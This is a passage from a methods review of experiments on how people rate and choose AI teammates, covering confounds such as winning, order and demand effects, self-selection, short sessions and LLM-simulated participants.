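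In an invented example, popularity has a standard deviation of 2 rating points among agents of the same type, and individual ratings of the same agent have a standard deviation of 7. With one rule-based agent, one learned agent and 50 people rating each, the standard error of the difference between the types is 3.2 points. With 5,000 people per agent, it is still 2.8. Spreading 50 people per type over ten agents of that type reduces it to 1.7.

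Another solution is to compare agents that differ in only one rule, as Mayer and colleagues did in the target game. Researchers can then attribute a difference in the results to that rule, though perhaps only for that kind of agent and that game.

### Winning and trusting

People may rate a partner highly because they won. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players each played a full game with an AI partner. On every turn, the player decided which of them would name a type of piece and which would choose a move with it. After the game, the players rated the AI from 0 to 6.

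The 13 winners averaged 3.36 for trust, and the eight who lost or drew averaged 2.44. With so few players, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.117), and the data are consistent with winning having any effect from slightly lowering trust to raising it by 2 points. Winners gave higher ratings on all four scales, but only the gap in team cohesion was significant (2.82 against 1.94, p = 0.025), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing four scales.

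If winning raises trust by 0.92 points, an agent that wins 70% of its games will score about 0.28 points higher on trust than one that wins 40%, even if people respond to no other difference between them. That gap is a valid part of the result when the question is which agent people will end up trusting, but researchers would be wrong to attribute it to how the agent communicates or shares the work.

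Winners may also have had better reason to trust the AI. It always played at a rating of 1500, typical of an intermediate club player, while participants ranged from 400 to 2200 and faced opponents near their own level. The AI was therefore much stronger than a weak player's opponent and much weaker than a strong player's. Researchers could isolate the effect of winning or losing by giving everyone an equally suitable partner and randomly assigning easy or hard opponents.

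Researchers could also measure opinions before the result is known. After an early move that "lost me my knight", one player began naming the pieces to limit what the AI could do. Nargund and colleagues recorded the choice of role on all 1,167 moves, so their data can show when such a change happens, unlike a questionnaire after the game.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most experimenters write their own rating statements, which makes results hard to compare. Attig and colleagues developed two standard questionnaires and tested them with 409 people: 94 Hanabi players, 182 people who checked facts with chatbots, and 133 electric-car drivers who rated a trip planner.

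The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how well a partner cooperated in a single task. Its 14 statements begin "I had the feeling that" and cover, for example, whether the partner made its aims clear, was predictable and responded to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements in three groups, about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution. People answer both on a six-point scale, and both have versions for human partners.

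The researchers tested the scales by checking whether answers to related statements rose and fell together, whether scores agreed with existing questionnaires, and whether they distinguished partners of different quality. The cooperativity scale did well, with an average internal consistency of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and it distinguished all three Hanabi partners. The researchers had dropped a fifteenth statement, about whether the partner realised that the two players had different approaches, because people were unsure how to answer it.

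The teaming scale had mixed results in Hanabi:

| Average score, from 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| One's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| All nine statements | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

People gave their own contribution similarly high ratings with every partner. They may have wanted to look good, or may have tried equally hard each time, since Hanabi gives players no way to avoid cooperating. Either way, including these answers in the total reduces the gap between the human partner and the learned agent from about 2 points, as measured on the other two groups of questions, to 1.2. Attig and colleagues advise reporting the groups separately.

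The two questionnaires also overlap. Cooperativity scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.83 with the teaming scores for the team and the partner. Cooperative partners may make people feel more like a team, but liking a partner could also raise every score in the same session. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest taking the two measurements at separate times and comparing the scores with behaviour, such as error rates or how often people say "we".

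Neither questionnaire asks whether people would choose the partner again. The cooperativity scale was highly consistent even for the trip planner, which the researchers consider a tool rather than a teammate. A high score therefore doesn't mean someone sees a system as a teammate, let alone prefers it to working alone.

### Partners people chose and partners they got

Most laboratory experiments assign people a partner, although outside the laboratory people often choose their own. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, recorded which partner people preferred before assigning them one. In two experiments, people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them an AI or a human for a five-minute text conversation and told them which it was.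 The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The partners were not teammates, because they offered support and did not share a task, but the design would work equally well for teammates.

| | Talked to an AI | Talked to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI | 358 people | 258 people |
| Chose a human | 171 people | 157 people |

People who chose an AI and got one rated the conversation higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wanting to continue than either group that talked to a human. People who chose a human but got an AI rated it no higher than those two groups did, except on satisfaction. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference probably came from how people experienced the messages.

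The average advantage of an AI partner therefore depends on who takes part. For satisfaction, the advantage was 1.22 points among people who had chosen an AI and 0.52 among those who had chosen a human. About 65% of this sample chose an AI, which gives an average of 0.98. If only 25% had chosen one, the same figures would give 0.70. A study that only assigns partners reports the average without showing the difference between the groups.

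Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people got what they chose, but getting one's choice made no significant difference among those who talked to a human. People who choose an AI may just like AI more, and would have enjoyed the conversation as much if nobody had asked them to choose. Or getting one's choice may always help, but people who chose an AI rated every partner more generously, which would hide the benefit among those who talked to a human. The controllable partner in Overcooked raised a similar problem, and the same remedy would work here. Researchers could record everyone's preference first, then offer only half of them a choice.

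A single conversation also changed what people wanted next. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose one in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift appeared regardless of which partner people had first chosen. As with Jiang and colleagues' selectors, preferences measured after people have tried a partner partly reflect that experience.

The shift was smaller over a longer period. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People could choose both. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the group assigned personal topics and 9.5 in the group that could choose its own topics, but barely changed in the group assigned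 impersonal ones.

Dropout may have affected these figures, because the final analysis covers only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. At the start, 31.6% of the personal-topic group favoured an AI, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal-topic group. If the groups were of similar size, random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap. People who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal-topic group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but that can't fully correct for who left.

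### Order, demand and recruitment

The order in which people meet two agents can also affect which they prefer. In the target game's crowded arena, people preferred the first agent at odds of about 2.9 to 1. Without counterbalancing, an agent that people always met first would have received 74% of the choices even if it was no better than its rival.

Counterbalancing removes most of this error. Suppose people would choose agent A over agent B at odds of 2 to 1, or 67% of the time, if order had no effect. With the same order effect, 85% choose A when it comes first and 41% when it comes second, an average of 63% rather than 67%. Counterbalancing also doesn't correct for contrast, where a clumsy agent seems worse after a skilled one than it would alone. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first agent each person met, though this leaves a smaller sample. In Siu and colleagues'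 2025 experiment, preferences between pairs of bots were roughly the same in either order.

A demand effect can be just as large. Suppose people have no preference between two agents, but one in five guesses which one the researchers favour and picks it to be helpful. That agent then gets 60% of the choices. Hiding the agents' names helps, but not when the feature under study is obvious, like the controls in Overcooked. Researchers can estimate the size of the effect by telling one random group that they expect people to prefer agent A and another that they expect people to prefer agent B. If the two groups make the same choices, a demand effect is unlikely to explain the result.

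Volunteers for AI experiments may also differ from the people who will use the agents. Attig and colleagues measured how readily people engage with technology, on a scale from 1 to 6. Students averaged 3.4, online participants 4.0 and electric-car drivers 4.9, compared with 3.61 in a representative sample of the general population. The chess study recruited 18 men and 3 women aged 18 to 29 from one club.

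A sample with too many technology enthusiasts can reverse a result. Suppose 70% of enthusiasts prefer an agent that acts without asking, but only 40% of other people do. Then 64% of people would prefer it in a sample that is 80% enthusiasts, but only 49% would in a workforce that is 30% enthusiasts. Researchers can correct for such differences by measuring the relevant trait and weighting the answers, but only if they recruit enough people who are less enthusiastic.

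### Minutes with an agent

No experiment described so far shows how people feel about a teammate that does several days' work before they see the result. A round with a partner lasted one minute in Coins and eight minutes in the office game. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time.

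Short sessions hide rare faults. If an agent makes a serious mistake once every two hours on average, only about 8% of people will see one in a ten-minute session. The rest will rate the agent without having seen its main weakness. Over 27 hours of work, a person could expect 13 or 14 such mistakes. Short sessions can also exaggerate faults that people would learn to work around.

Even within one experiment, people can spend more time with some agents than with others. Siu and colleagues' sessions took 30 to 90 minutes, and better performance generally meant longer sessions. People therefore tended to spend less time with the worst partners and had less chance to get used to them.

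Running longer studies creates the dropout problem that Shi and colleagues faced. A better design would let people change or drop their agent each week and count those decisions as results instead of missing data.

### Simulated participants

Long studies are expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of people. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) describes a test on 133 published findings about the effects of media. The simulated people reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 27% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Some of the original interactions may have been false positives, but the low rate is still a serious limitation for research on teammates, where interactions are common. For example, the target-game agent that took the easiest targets was popular when targets were scarce and unpopular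 when they were plentiful.

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested simulated respondents by rerunning six political science studies with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The studies were conjoint experiments, the method Wang and colleagues used to study hiring systems. Each simulated respondent had a real respondent's demographic details and saw the same options.

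The simulated respondents always matched the overall shares in which people chose each feature, but this is a weak test. The researchers allowed a distance of up to 0.3 between the two sets of shares, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. If a feature appears in half of the options and raises the chance of choosing an option by 5 percentage points, which is typical of such studies, it appears in 52.5% of the chosen options. Choosing by coin toss would produce 50%, a distance of only about 0.02.

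The models did worse on stricter tests. They usually predicted the direction of an effect correctly, but their estimates of its size were often off by more than 5 percentage points, which is as large as a typical effect. No model predicted individual people's choices well enough to meet the researchers' standard, and results often differed more between models than sampling error would explain. The models may also have seen the published results during training, which would make them seem more accurate than they are.

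Hung and colleagues avoided the most advanced models, so current models may do better. Even if the simulated answers in these studies matched people's answers perfectly, that would show only that a model can predict how people respond to written descriptions. To simulate an experiment with a teammate, the model would also have to predict how someone feels after an agent has spent three minutes taking their targets. For now, simulated participants are most useful for finding confusing questions before researchers pay real people to answer them.

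### The experiments side by side

No earlier experiment avoids all of these problems, and the ones that isolate a feature best tend to have the weakest incentives. The target game isolated single rules but paid everyone the same. When pay depended on which teammate people chose, they may simply have chosen the one they expected to earn them the most. People who knowingly gave up money for control were deciding whether to delegate a single decision, not working with a teammate.

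A single experiment could combine some of these strengths. Participants could play with two of Mayer and colleagues' agents, learn how much each usually earns, and then choose to play a longer paid session with either agent or alone. Researchers could vary the pay for each option to measure how much pay people would give up for a more considerate partner.

The table compares the main experiments from the earlier sections.

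| Experiment | What the researchers varied | How people expressed a preference | What depended on the answer | Main unresolved confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues 2021, Hanabi | Rule-based or learned agent | Comparison on rating scales | Nothing | One agent of each type, and only one used familiar conventions |
| Siu and colleagues 2025, Hanabi | Eight existing agents | Ratings | Nothing | Too few agents to separate their traits |
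| Attig and colleagues, Hanabi | Human, rule-based or learned partner | Ratings | Nothing | One agent of each type |
| McKee and colleagues, Coins, Studies 1 and 2 | Concern for the other player, and clumsiness | Comparison on a five-point scale | Nothing | Skilled selfish agents also did more harm |
| McKee and colleagues, Coins, Study 3 | The same | Keeping the agent or playing alone | Pay from one more round | Playing alone may have paid more or less |
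| Mayer and colleagues, target game | One planning rule at a time | Forced choice | Nothing | Considerate agents also let people claim targets |
| Gao and colleagues, Honor of Kings | Training to support players' own goals | Ratings | Nothing | Players expected help with those goals |
| McDonald and Gonzalez, Overcooked, second experiment | Whether players saw or chose the settings | Choice of partner for a final round | A bonus per dish | Players with control also got the behaviour they wanted |
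| Salikutluk and colleagues, office game | Level of autonomy | Ratings | Nothing | The number of messages changed too |
| Chen and colleagues, programming | Whether and how often the assistant spoke first | Choice between assistant and chatbot | Nothing | The chatbot could not see the code |
| Pu and colleagues, programming | Acting unasked, and visibility | Ratings | Nothing | Unasked messages and edits came together |
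| Zhu and colleagues, bargaining | Adviser, coach or delegate | Choice of mode for a further game | Nothing | Players could not tell which mode paid best |
| Owens and colleagues, quiz bets | Whose answer decides the bet | Repeated bets | $20 for a winning bet | Showing people their own estimates may change their bets |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, shapes | The algorithm's success rate and fee | Choosing or delegating | Up to £10 | People may enjoy guessing |
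| Wang and colleagues, hiring | The AI's role, error rate and safeguards | Forced choice between descriptions | Nothing | Safeguards had no drawbacks |
| Jiang and colleagues, investment game | Whether icons identified the bots | Repeated choice of partner | A bonus based on points | Bots were also much more generous than humans |
| Pochampally and colleagues, OpenClaw | The task | Ratings | Nothing | Only the email both reached another person and could not be undone |
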